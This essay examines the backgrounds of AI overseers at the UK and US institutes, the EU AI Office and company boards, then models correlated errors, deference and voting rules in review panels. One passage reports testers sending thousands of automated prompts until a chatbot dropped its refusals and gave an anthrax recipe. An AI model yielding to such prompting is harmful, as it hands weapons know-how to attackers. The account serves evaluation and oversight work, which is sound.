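# Recruiting AI overseers from aviation, nuclear safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, economics and social science

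## Who oversees advanced AI today, and which fields do they come from?

An AI overseer is a person who tests, audits, reviews or regulates artificial intelligence systems. Some work for governments, some for outside firms and non-profits that evaluate these systems, and some on the review boards of the companies that build them. Few governments employed AI overseers before 2023, when Britain founded an institute to test the most advanced models.

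Many of the people in these posts trained in machine learning, the study of computer systems that learn from data, and a good number came from the companies whose products they now check. A body that wants a wider range of judgement could also recruit from aviation, nuclear safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, economics or social science. These recruits might form independent opinions, or they might end up repeating those of the machine-learning specialists.

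Four terms help distinguish those outcomes. An *insider* is an overseer trained in machine learning, who has usually worked in AI laboratories or the AI safety research community. An *outside recruit* is an overseer whose training and main career are in another field. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that tend to occur together, so that when one overseer is wrong, the others are probably wrong in the same way. Five testers who all learned the same technique for drawing dangerous answers out of a model will all miss whatever that technique misses, and so will a sixth with the same training. *Deference* means reporting another person's judgement, wholly or partly, in place of one's own. A toxicologist who doubts a test result but signs off on it because the machine-learning team seems confident has deferred, and the signature gives the oversight body no additional information.

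### What overseers do, and why there are more of them

Much of the work is testing. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), describes how four specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, but the chatbot refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

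Overseers also review the safety frameworks that companies publish, which set out which dangers the developers test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Overseers judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the company kept to its plan. An audit is a formal version of that check by an outside party. Overseers advise ministers and officials too. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist until 2026, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that in his first days there he had to check the technical details in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024.

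AISI tests models by invitation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

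Newer laws depend less on developers' goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. Since then, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

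Each of these duties on a developer requires someone else to read the framework, investigate the incident or carry out the audit. Private oversight work is growing too. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the British AI assurance sector, whose organisations evaluate AI systems and vouch for them, accounts for 12,500 jobs.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large and has published more about its staff than most such bodies. It had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 advertisement *Director AISI*.

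In the first half of 2026, the AI Security Institute's best-known leaders came from a small number of backgrounds. Its description of itself from that period lists Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, as interim director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Irving had led research teams in AI companies and came to the institute from Google DeepMind. Christopher Summerfield, the research director, is a cognitive scientist from the University of Oxford who had also worked at DeepMind. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor and an early backer of the AI developer Anthropic. He sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute.

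Three of those five had worked for OpenAI or DeepMind, but only Irving is clearly an insider. Leung and Summerfield are harder to classify because neither made a career as a machine-learning engineer, yet both spent time inside laboratories that build advanced AI. It is hard to tell from a biography how much of a laboratory's outlook a person carries into a later job, and this difficulty affects any count of overseers by field.

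Most of that group has since changed roles. In August 2026 the institute named Henry de Zoete director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, while Beaumont returned to GCHQ, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. Irving left to found a non-profit research organisation. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the prime minister as the institute's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

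Both men came to AI from outside machine-learning research. De Zoete founded a technology start-up and was a special adviser in the Department for Education. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* also credits him with setting up the institute as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Burnikell is a career civil servant who worked on the government's Covid-19 and Ukraine taskforces. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he then became head of safety in the taskforce that turned into AISI, and later ran the institute's technical research teams as deputy director of its research unit. Because both have worked on AI alongside insiders since 2023, they are poor examples of recruits who bring a fresh perspective.

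The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisements for two equal co-leaders show how it divides its work more clearly than the biographies do. The director would run policy, national security and operations, and needed either a strong understanding of AI or a proven ability to pick up technical expertise fast, so a former air-safety regulator could in principle have qualified. The advertisement for *Chief Research Officer*, who would decide what the institute tests and what the results mean, made a significant body of original research in frontier AI an essential criterion, which limited the post to people already in the field.

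The closest thing to a list of AISI staff below the top is the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which records senior-paid staff whom departments hired outside the normal open competition. It lists 15 AISI appointees, notified between April and October 2025, all on 24-month terms. Seven have engineering titles, such as research engineer or software engineering lead. The other eight include a head of testing, a head of alignment (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended), a chief information security officer and a data scientist for "societal resilience". None of the titles refers to biology, chemistry, aviation, nuclear safety or economics.

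That count supports few conclusions. A research engineer may hold a doctorate in any science, and the list covers only one pay band. The Commission also leaves out anyone whose name the government withholds for confidentiality, which seems more likely for specialists in biological weapons than for software engineers. The Star's article calls the institute a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, but it gives no numbers, and the phrase may describe the institute's work more than its staff's backgrounds.

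The AI Security Institute also recruits from other fields. *Expression of Interest*, the advertisement for its chemical and biological team, invites applications from people with experience in molecular and synthetic biology, chemistry, biosecurity or threat assessment, as well as machine learning and research engineering. The team studies how far a model could help someone make a weapon, so it needs someone who knows how weapons are made. Even so, the institute's vacancies in October 2026 included a senior software engineer for this team and an engineering lead for the team that studies how AI influences people, so both teams needed engineers even though their subjects are biology and psychology.

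### The US institute

The American counterpart, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency of the Commerce Department. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from April 2024, gives degrees and careers for five new appointees, so the institute's early leaders can be counted by field.

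Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had a doctorate in computer science and had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, had trained as a social anthropologist. Rob Reich, a senior adviser, was a political science professor with a doctorate in the philosophy of education. Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, was a lawyer. Mark Latonero, who ran international engagement, had a doctorate on the social impact of new technologies.

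The leadership looks less mixed than a count of one insider and four outsiders implies. Christiano, the insider, was to design and conduct the tests of advanced models, while the others were responsible for vision, operations, relations with civil society and relations with foreign governments. Russell, counted here as an outsider, had spent years running AI research programmes and was directing a university's AI division when he took the job.

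The Trump administration later reorganised the body as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its leadership has been unsettled. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then picked someone else while he was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). His replacement, Chris Fall, was a former Energy Department official who had spent nearly four years as a vice president at the research non-profit MITRE (MeriTalk, *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*). Fall resigned in July after three months (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and still led both organisations in September (ANSI, 2026, *Movers and Shakers*). Raman is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who has researched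 atomic force microscopy and human biomechanics.

Within a few months, the centre's leadership went from a prospective insider to two scientists from elsewhere. No published list gives the backgrounds of the staff beneath them, but some individual backgrounds are public. CAISI's lead for data centre security, Bennett Tomlinson, has more than ten years in offensive cybersecurity, which involves breaking into clients' systems to find their weak points, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Bennett Tomlinson*. Tomlinson is an outside recruit doing technical work, and in the posts described so far that combination is most common in security.

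### The EU and the companies

The European Union's enforcing body is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. When the Commission presented the office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists, but did not say how many of each. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to dangerous models. Article 68 of the AI Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers and to have scientific or technical expertise in AI. A nuclear safety engineer who has never worked on AI would have trouble qualifying. The independence requirement excludes people with financial ties to AI developers, but does little to exclude people with the same training as the developers' staff.

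AI companies have also recruited overseers from medicine, national security and global health. OpenAI's board added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and former head of the Gates Foundation, in March 2024, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US National Security Agency, in June 2024. Nakasone also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews the company's safety decisions. When OpenAI gave the committee independent status in September 2024, its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors. Its trustees have included Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation.

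Board members mostly work from what staff bring them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that the Frontier Red Team, which runs Anthropic's own tests of cybersecurity risk, has been part of an in-house institute led by co-founder Jack Clark since March 2026. A public health expert on a board can ask hard questions about such a team's report. But to form a separate view of the model, the expert would need access and technical help that the team itself controls, which makes it easy to defer to the team.

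### The worry about a closed community

The best-known statement of the worry, now dated, is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024). Ahmed and colleagues argued that several overlapping groups had merged into a single community with its own way of producing knowledge. The groups had formed around effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) and the study of threats to human survival. The paper examined four ways the community sustained itself: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Its members then took jobs across technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

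If developers, outside evaluators and government institutes all recruit through the same forums and career advisers, reviewers in all three groups may share the same assumptions and fail to question them in a developer's argument. Christiano's career shows how closely these groups are connected. Before he joined the US institute, he had worked for a developer, founded a research non-profit and launched the testing project that became METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

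Irving, who had led safety work at the companies, makes a similar point about them. He says their safety work covers a fairly narrow range of the available strategies, partly because of "a dose of groupthink", and admits that he undervalued independent research himself until he had left. This is one person's testimony, and Irving was about to start an independent research organisation, which gave him a reason to stress what the companies miss.

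Some evidence also suggests that outside checking is rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten AI alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external attack test of its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as about 28 per cent, and Navaie did all the coding alone. The study would have counted checks by other machine-learning groups, so it does not measure whether checkers come from other professions.

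None of this shows that insiders' errors are correlated, which would need separate evidence. Ahmed and colleagues interpreted a culture without checking anyone's judgements against what later happened. People who read the same forums can disagree fiercely, and Irving describes wide disagreement over whether humans could plausibly lose control of AI systems, and how.

### The case for recruiting widely, and the case against

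*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) made an early case for recruiting from outside AI. Irving, several years before he joined AISI, and the philosopher Amanda Askell wrote it while they were researchers at OpenAI. The paper pointed out that many plans for safe AI rely on asking people what they want and training the system on the answers. But people have biases, lack knowledge, and answer differently depending on how a question is worded. A training method could therefore be mathematically sound and still fail because of the humans in it.

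Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method works only if judges tend to favour the truthful side. The AI systems of 2019 could not argue well enough to test that, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people in all the roles. They wanted researchers who knew how to run careful studies of human reasoning to help with these experiments.

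The argument here is that recruits supply skills the machine-learning team lacks. AISI's work on human influence is a good example, including a 2025 study which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. Irving and Askell's paper gives little support to the further hope that outside recruits will make different mistakes from insiders about whether a model is safe. A psychologist may design an excellent experiment but accept the engineers' view of everything else. The more closely a new judge's errors match those of the people already there, the less an oversight body gains from adding that judge.

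The first argument against recruiting from other fields is that technical staff are scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call them AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. When a body has 100 technical staff and developers release new models every few weeks, each outside recruit takes a place that could have gone to a tester. Reviewers who cannot run tests must also rely on colleagues who can. On this view, a panel of distinguished outsiders is worse than no panel, because it makes the conclusions of the same few engineers look independently reviewed.

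The anthrax test supports this argument only in part. Extracting the recipe took people who could write an algorithm to attack the model, and a microbiologist without that skill would have stopped at the first refusal. But judging whether the recipe would work takes a microbiologist. An engineer who cannot tell a working protocol from a plausible fake may raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. So for biological and chemical risks, the choice between testers and subject experts is partly a false one. It is much more real for the loss of human control over AI, because no other profession has direct experience of that hazard and outside recruits can offer only general habits of safety work.

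### Pay, vetting and hiring rules

An oversight body can hire only the people its rules and budget allow. AISI offers technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Machine-learning researchers have turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, and some call it a "tour of duty". The same salary would probably be a pay rise for a university biologist. But at the top level only £76,475 of the £145,000 is base pay, and the rest is an allowance for technical talent. An outside recruit in a post not classed as technical would presumably not receive the allowance.

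Nationality rules also favour technical applicants. The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that it will consider people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor visas, while other roles require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or similar. Technical applicants take skills assessments such as coding tests, although the institute adapts the process to the role. Posts in the chemical and biological team require Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance. Applicants for these posts must have lived in the UK for at least five of the last ten years, so a foreign biosecurity expert who has just arrived is ineligible.

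The institute has also been allowed to fill some civil service posts quickly, without open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the regulator let AISI do this because the top candidates expected to start work about a week after applying, and because the jobs required specialised AI and technical skills that the government did not have. The reasoning is sensible, but the exemption sped up the hiring of technical specialists, the group the institute already had most of.

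Government hiring is slower in the United States. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, found that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months and that a top-level security clearance can take more than a year. Many AI experts in the country cannot get a clearance because they are not citizens. Conflict-of-interest rules are a heavy burden for people who hold shares or options in AI companies, and the scheme that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and other non-profit bodies excludes commercial developers. Nuclear inspectors rarely own stock options in AI companies, and academic economists can come on loan, so on these two counts outside recruits are easier to hire than people from AI companies.

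## When do recruits from another field reduce a panel's shared errors?

An outside recruit takes a post that could have gone to another insider, so a panel with outsiders should be compared with an all-insider panel of the same size. Suppose ten overseers each estimate how much a new model would raise a novice's chance of producing a dangerous pathogen, and the oversight body acts on the average. Averaging helps when one overseer's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, but it doesn't reduce an error that all ten share.

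### What ten similar judges are worth

If a judge's errors average zero, their *variance*, written σ², is the average of the squared error. The *correlation* between two judges' errors, written ρ, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together in exact proportion.

Add up the errors of n judges, and the variance of the total contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each judge paired with each other judge. Taking the average means dividing the total by n, which divides the variance by n²:

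variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Extra judges shrink only the part that has n underneath it. The other part, ρσ², stays however many people the body hires. Since n fully independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n, it is easy to work out how many independent judges would match the real panel. This is the *effective number of judges*:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

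In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated how many independent judges a panel of correlated judges is worth, and found the upper limits "remarkably low". If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, ten judges are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones. Five are already worth about 1.5, so the second five add less than 0.1. No panel at that correlation, however large, is worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

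Experts' estimates often have correlations of 0.6 or higher with each other. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the magazine's yearly advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among doctors and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. A correlation of 0.6 between estimates does not establish the same correlation between errors, because two forecasters who were always right would agree perfectly and have no errors to share. Broomell and Budescu checked how much agreement accuracy alone would force on experts, and concluded that it explains only part of the agreement researchers observe.

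### Why experts make the same mistakes

Experts in one field tend to have similar training, read the same data and use the same statistical tools. Broomell and Budescu studied which of these matters most. In their model, each expert's judgment is a weighted average of several pieces of information, or cues, plus random noise. Two experts agree more when they weight the cues alike and when the cues are correlated. Over most of the range that Broomell and Budescu examined, the correlation between the cues had the larger effect.

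A small calculation with their model illustrates the size of the effect. Take eight cues, each correlated at 0.5 with every other. One expert averages only the first four, and a second averages only the last four. Without noise, their opinions correlate at 0.8 even though they share no cues, because the two sets of cues mostly agree. If the cues were uncorrelated, the opinions would be too.

Broomell and Budescu also tested the model on 16 people who played fantasy baseball, in which players pick imaginary teams and score points from real athletes' statistics. The participants estimated the value of unnamed athletes from a few statistics. Two of the groups saw four statistics each. The participants' estimates correlated at 0.88 when the statistics had an average correlation of 0.74, and at 0.77 when that average was 0.49. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, though the sample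 is tiny and the task is far simpler than judging an AI system.

Hiring from another profession may not be enough to give a panel independent opinions. A nuclear safety engineer who reads the machine-learning team's own test report may weigh its findings differently but will probably still reach a similar conclusion. A recruit who brings separate evidence, such as laboratory experience of where a protocol usually fails, is more likely to make different errors, provided that evidence is more than another measurement of the same thing.

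Noise also lowers the correlation between overseers' judgments. An overseer who is partly guessing will agree less with colleagues, but Broomell and Budescu warn that no reasonable decision-maker would seek out unreliable experts for that reason.

### Five insiders and five outside recruits

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Each overseer's error has a variance of 1, and errors correlate at 0.6 between two people from the same field and at 0.2 between people from different fields. In the table, "effective number" is the number of independent insiders who would together be as accurate as the panel.

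| Panel | Variance of the average | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five insiders | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Ten insiders | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Five insiders and five recruits, no deference | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| The same, recruits move halfway to the insiders | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| The same, recruits defer fully | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Recruits with twice the error variance, equal weights | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| The same recruits, with 27% of the weight | 0.57 | 1.7 |

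For ten insiders the formula gives 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64. For the mixed panel, call the insiders' average error I and the recruits' average error R. Each group of five has a variance of 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. Every pairing of an insider with a recruit has a covariance (the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, here both 1) of 0.2, so I and R also have a covariance of 0.2. The panel's error is (I + R)/2, and its variance is

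(0.68 + 0.68 + 2 × 0.2)/4 = 0.44

That is about 31 per cent less than ten insiders achieve, from people who are individually no more accurate.

The first few recruits bring most of the benefit. Replacing one of the ten insiders with a recruit lowers the variance from 0.64 to about 0.57, more than a third of the whole gain. Going from four recruits to five lowers it only from 0.448 to 0.440, because recruits from the same field share blind spots, just as machine-learning researchers do. Two people from each of five fields, with the same correlations, would bring the variance down to 0.32. On this arithmetic, a body with a few spare posts should spread them over several professions before it hires a second person from any of them.

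Research on AI models has found a similar pattern. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that models from the same family correlate substantially more than models from different families do. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared theories by people and by AI systems, and found that pooling helped human crowds more than AI crowds of the same size because the humans' theories were more varied. The size of the gain from mixing fields depends on the correlation between, say, a toxicologist and a machine-learning engineer, and neither result gives a value for it. If errors correlated at 0.5 across fields instead of 0.2, the mixed panel's variance would be 0.59, not much lower than that of ten insiders.

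### What deference costs

Now suppose that each recruit sees the insiders' average before reporting and moves a fraction d of the way towards it. The recruits' average report then has an error of (1 − d)R + dI. Averaging it with the insiders' own reports gives a panel error of

[(1 + d)/2] I + [(1 − d)/2] R

The recruits still make up half of the panel, but their original judgement has less than half of the weight. When they move halfway, the insiders' view counts for three quarters and the variance is

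(9/16 × 0.68) + (1/16 × 0.68) + (2 × 3/16 × 0.2) = 0.50

The variance is 0.44 + 0.24d². When d is 1, the variance is 0.68, the same as for the five insiders alone, and hiring five more insiders instead would have made it slightly lower. Because d is squared, mild deference adds little variance. The recruits would have to move about 91 per cent of the way before the mixed panel became worse than ten insiders.

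Deferring to the insiders can look like good practice to a recruit because it makes the recruit's own report more accurate, even though it makes the panel less accurate. A recruit who reports independently has an error variance of 1. If the same recruit moves halfway to the insiders' average, that variance falls by almost half, to (1 + 0.68 + 2 × 0.2)/4 = 0.52. A body that scores its overseers individually on accuracy therefore gives them a reason to defer, whatever their other reasons.

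The loss comes from counting the insiders' views twice, once in their own reports and again in the recruits' reports. If the body knew that every recruit had moved halfway toward the insiders' view, it could bring the variance back to 0.44 by averaging only the recruits' reports, which already contain equal parts of both views. In practice nobody knows how far each recruit moved, and if recruits defer fully, their reports no longer contain their own views. Collecting the recruits' estimates before they see anyone else's avoids the problem.

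*The Interaction Tax* (2026) gives a measured example from teams of AI agents built from different companies' models. Together, the models covered tasks that no single model could. Once the agents read one another's full solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229, and most of the advantage of mixing models could disappear within a single round. Language models may defer to one another more easily than people with professional reputations do, so this speed is weak evidence of how fast a human panel would converge. But the mechanism is the same, in that exchanging ideas makes them more alike.

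### Less accurate recruits, and errors that everyone shares

The example has so far treated a recruit as being as good a judge of AI as an insider. That will often be false, particularly in the first year. Suppose the recruits' errors have a variance of 2 while the correlations stay the same. The recruits' average then has a variance of 2 × 0.68 = 1.36, and its covariance with the insiders' average is 0.2 × √2, or about 0.283. With equal weights the panel's variance is

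(0.68 + 1.36 + 2 × 0.283)/4 = 0.65

The benefit of hiring from another field has gone. But equal weights are a choice. The weight on the recruits that gives the smallest variance is

(0.68 − 0.283) / (0.68 + 1.36 − 2 × 0.283) = 0.27

With 27 per cent of the weight on the recruits and 73 per cent on the insiders, the variance falls to 0.57, which is again lower than for ten insiders. At the best weights, the mixed panel has the lower variance until the recruits' error variance is about three and a half times the insiders'.

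The weights are hard to estimate because this requires a record of past judgements and their outcomes, which hardly exists for rare or catastrophic dangers. An insider who chairs the panel may also set the recruits' weight near zero and justify this as an adjustment for accuracy. Without a record, equal weights are probably safer when recruits know the subject under review, and riskier when they must judge something far from their experience.

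No choice of weights can remove a *shared bias*, which is an error that everyone on the panel makes in the same direction. This can happen when every overseer relies on tests that fail to draw out what a model can do. The panel's average squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. If all ten overseers underrate a danger by 0.5, that adds 0.25 to the average squared error of any of the panels above, and hiring a thousand more people with the same bias would not reduce it. If only the insiders underrate the danger, a panel that is half recruits underrates it by 0.25 on average, which adds about 0.06.

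A shared bias is also easy to overlook, because correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together from case to case. If every overseer's scores were shifted down by half a point in every case, the correlation between their errors would not change. An oversight body could therefore find low correlations between its staff's errors even if they were all wrong about every model in the same direction.

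### When the answer is yes or no

Averages are less useful when a review ends in a decision to release a model or hold it back, as many do. The classic result on votes is the 1785 jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. If each juror has a better than even chance of being right and they all vote independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the jury grows. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys later versions, some of which reach less optimistic conclusions. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that positive correlation between voters weakens the theorem, as *When Agents Disagree* recounts.

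In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List raise the most damaging objection to applying Condorcet's jury theorem to expert panels. The theorem assumes that each juror's judgment depends on the truth independently of the other jurors' judgments. In many expert panels, members judge from the same evidence, so their judgments depend on the truth only through that evidence. If the evidence is misleading, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

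An overseer whom everyone follows has a similar effect. Suppose each reviewer would be right 80 per cent of the time alone, but copies a respected colleague with some fixed probability. When the colleague is wrong, a reviewer can be right only by judging independently. The majority of a large panel will usually still be right if each reviewer has a better than even chance of doing so, which requires a copying rate below 37.5 per cent. Above that rate, a small panel may still outvote a mistaken colleague by luck, but the chance of this approaches zero as the panel grows. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this kind of influence into ordinary correlation coefficients, so that results about opinion leaders also apply to correlated voters.

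Two reviewers are enough to see what correlation does to safety. Each misses a real danger 20 per cent of the time, and either one can stop a release by objecting, so a dangerous model gets through only if both miss it. The probability of that is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

If two reviewers each miss the danger in 20 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both miss it in 4 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it in 12 per cent. The result is the same if the second reviewer copies the first in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest. If the second reviewer always defers to the first, both miss it in 20 per cent of cases, because the second catches nothing the first missed.

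The rule's drawback is that either reviewer can also stop a safe model. Suppose each raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of safe models, and the same correlations apply.

| Relation between the two reviewers | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 19% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Full deference | 20% | 10% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A single reviewer lets 10 dangerous models through and stops 95 safe ones. Adding a second, independent reviewer catches 8 more dangerous models and stops about 86 more safe ones, or roughly 11 unnecessary stops for each extra dangerous model caught. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches only 4 more dangerous models and stops about 43 more safe ones, which is the same ratio. So an oversight body that finds this ratio acceptable should want the most independent second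 reviewer it can get, while one that finds it too high should reconsider whether a single objection ought to be enough to stop a model.

If both reviewers must object before a release is blocked, independent reviewers would stop only 1 per cent of safe models but let 36 per cent of dangerous ones through, more than a single reviewer would. A body that recruits from other fields and then requires consensus to block a release may therefore catch fewer dangerous models than before. A single objection could instead trigger another test, which is less disruptive than blocking the release and still makes use of the dissent.

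*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that in larger panels that decide by majority vote, a little correlation between otherwise independent members, each better than chance, makes both kinds of error more common. The paper also proves that as the correlation approaches 1, every rule of the form "at least this many votes" performs like a single member, so changing the voting threshold cannot help a panel whose members all think alike.

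The margin of a vote matters as well as its outcome. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example in which 14 independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right about 94 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when the split is 8 to 6. A minister who hears only that "the panel approved the model" doesn't learn how close the vote was.

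### Can diversity beat ability?

People who argue for mixed teams often cite a stronger claim than anything above, that a varied group of weaker problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best ones (Hong and Page, 2004, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*). Hong and Page imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 reasonably capable applicants and must choose between 20 of the top scorers and 20 applicants picked at random. They argue that under certain conditions it should choose the random group.

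Their evidence was a computer simulation and a theorem. The simulation placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver was a search program with three step lengths between 1 and 12. From its current position, it tried each step in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. The next program started from that point, and the search ended only when no program in the group could find a higher value. Averaged over 50 trials, the ten best individual programs reached 92.56 as a group, while ten chosen at random reached 94.53. The best programs tended to have the same step lengths, so they got stuck at the same points.

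The theorem requires that no problem-solver always finds the best answer, that for every answer except the best, someone can improve on it, and that one problem-solver is the best individually. If the pool is large enough, a randomly drawn group will then outperform a group of the same size made up of the top individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized nearly all of this in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She gave a counterexample with four possible answers, two of them equally good, that meets the theorem's conditions but contradicts its conclusion. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but she considered the repaired version trivial. The proof lets the pool contain unlimited copies of each problem-solver, so "the best fifty" are fifty copies of the single best one, and the extra copies add nothing. The random group wins because it contains at least one of every kind,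 but no employer chooses between groups like these. Thompson also pointed out that the simulation does not meet the theorem's conditions. When she built groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, they did worse than a typical random group, and she attributed the original result to randomness.

In his reply at the end of The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, Page accepted that the published proof had left out the assumption about ties, which he regarded as a technicality. He called the theorem's conditions "rather strong" and said that ability can beat diversity under other conditions, a more modest position than the slogan that diversity trumps ability.

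Later evidence on the simulation favours Hong and Page over Thompson. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran it on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group won on 97.6 per cent of them. They then chose groups whose members' step lengths covered as many of the available numbers as possible. Those groups beat the random ones, which suggests that the benefit comes from covering different approaches and not from randomness.

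But the same researchers found that the "best" programs on a landscape of random values were lucky rather than expert, because a program that did well on one problem did no better than others on the next. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values and skill carried over from one problem to another. With step lengths up to 12, groups of the best performers then did slightly better than random groups. Random groups came out ahead again when a wider range of step lengths was available, and the best performers compared more favourably in small groups than in large ones. In AI oversight, the case for choosing the best performers over a more varied panel therefore depends a good deal on whether skill at testing last year's models carries over to this year's.

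Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, give a less flattering account of the simulation. It had only twelve step lengths, so nearly half of the random groups held all twelve between them and could try everything. They accept the proof of the theorem but think it shows only that diversity beats ability in some case, which is too weak a claim to support responsible conclusions about a real team of a particular size. They still think that cognitive diversity probably helps groups solve problems. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further and offers a rival theorem, with revised assumptions, under which ability beats diversity. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) still cites the original theorem as a mathematical reason to expect diverse groups to outperform experts.

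The part of Hong and Page's result that survives is close to the reading of the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson, who compares the problem to picking a relay team. Choosing the fastest runners is obviously right for a relay, but Hong and Page showed that it isn't true by definition that the best individuals make the best team. This gives an oversight body good reason to question a hiring process that ranks all candidates on one machine-learning test, but no reason to prefer a weak candidate from an unusual field to a strong one from a familiar field.

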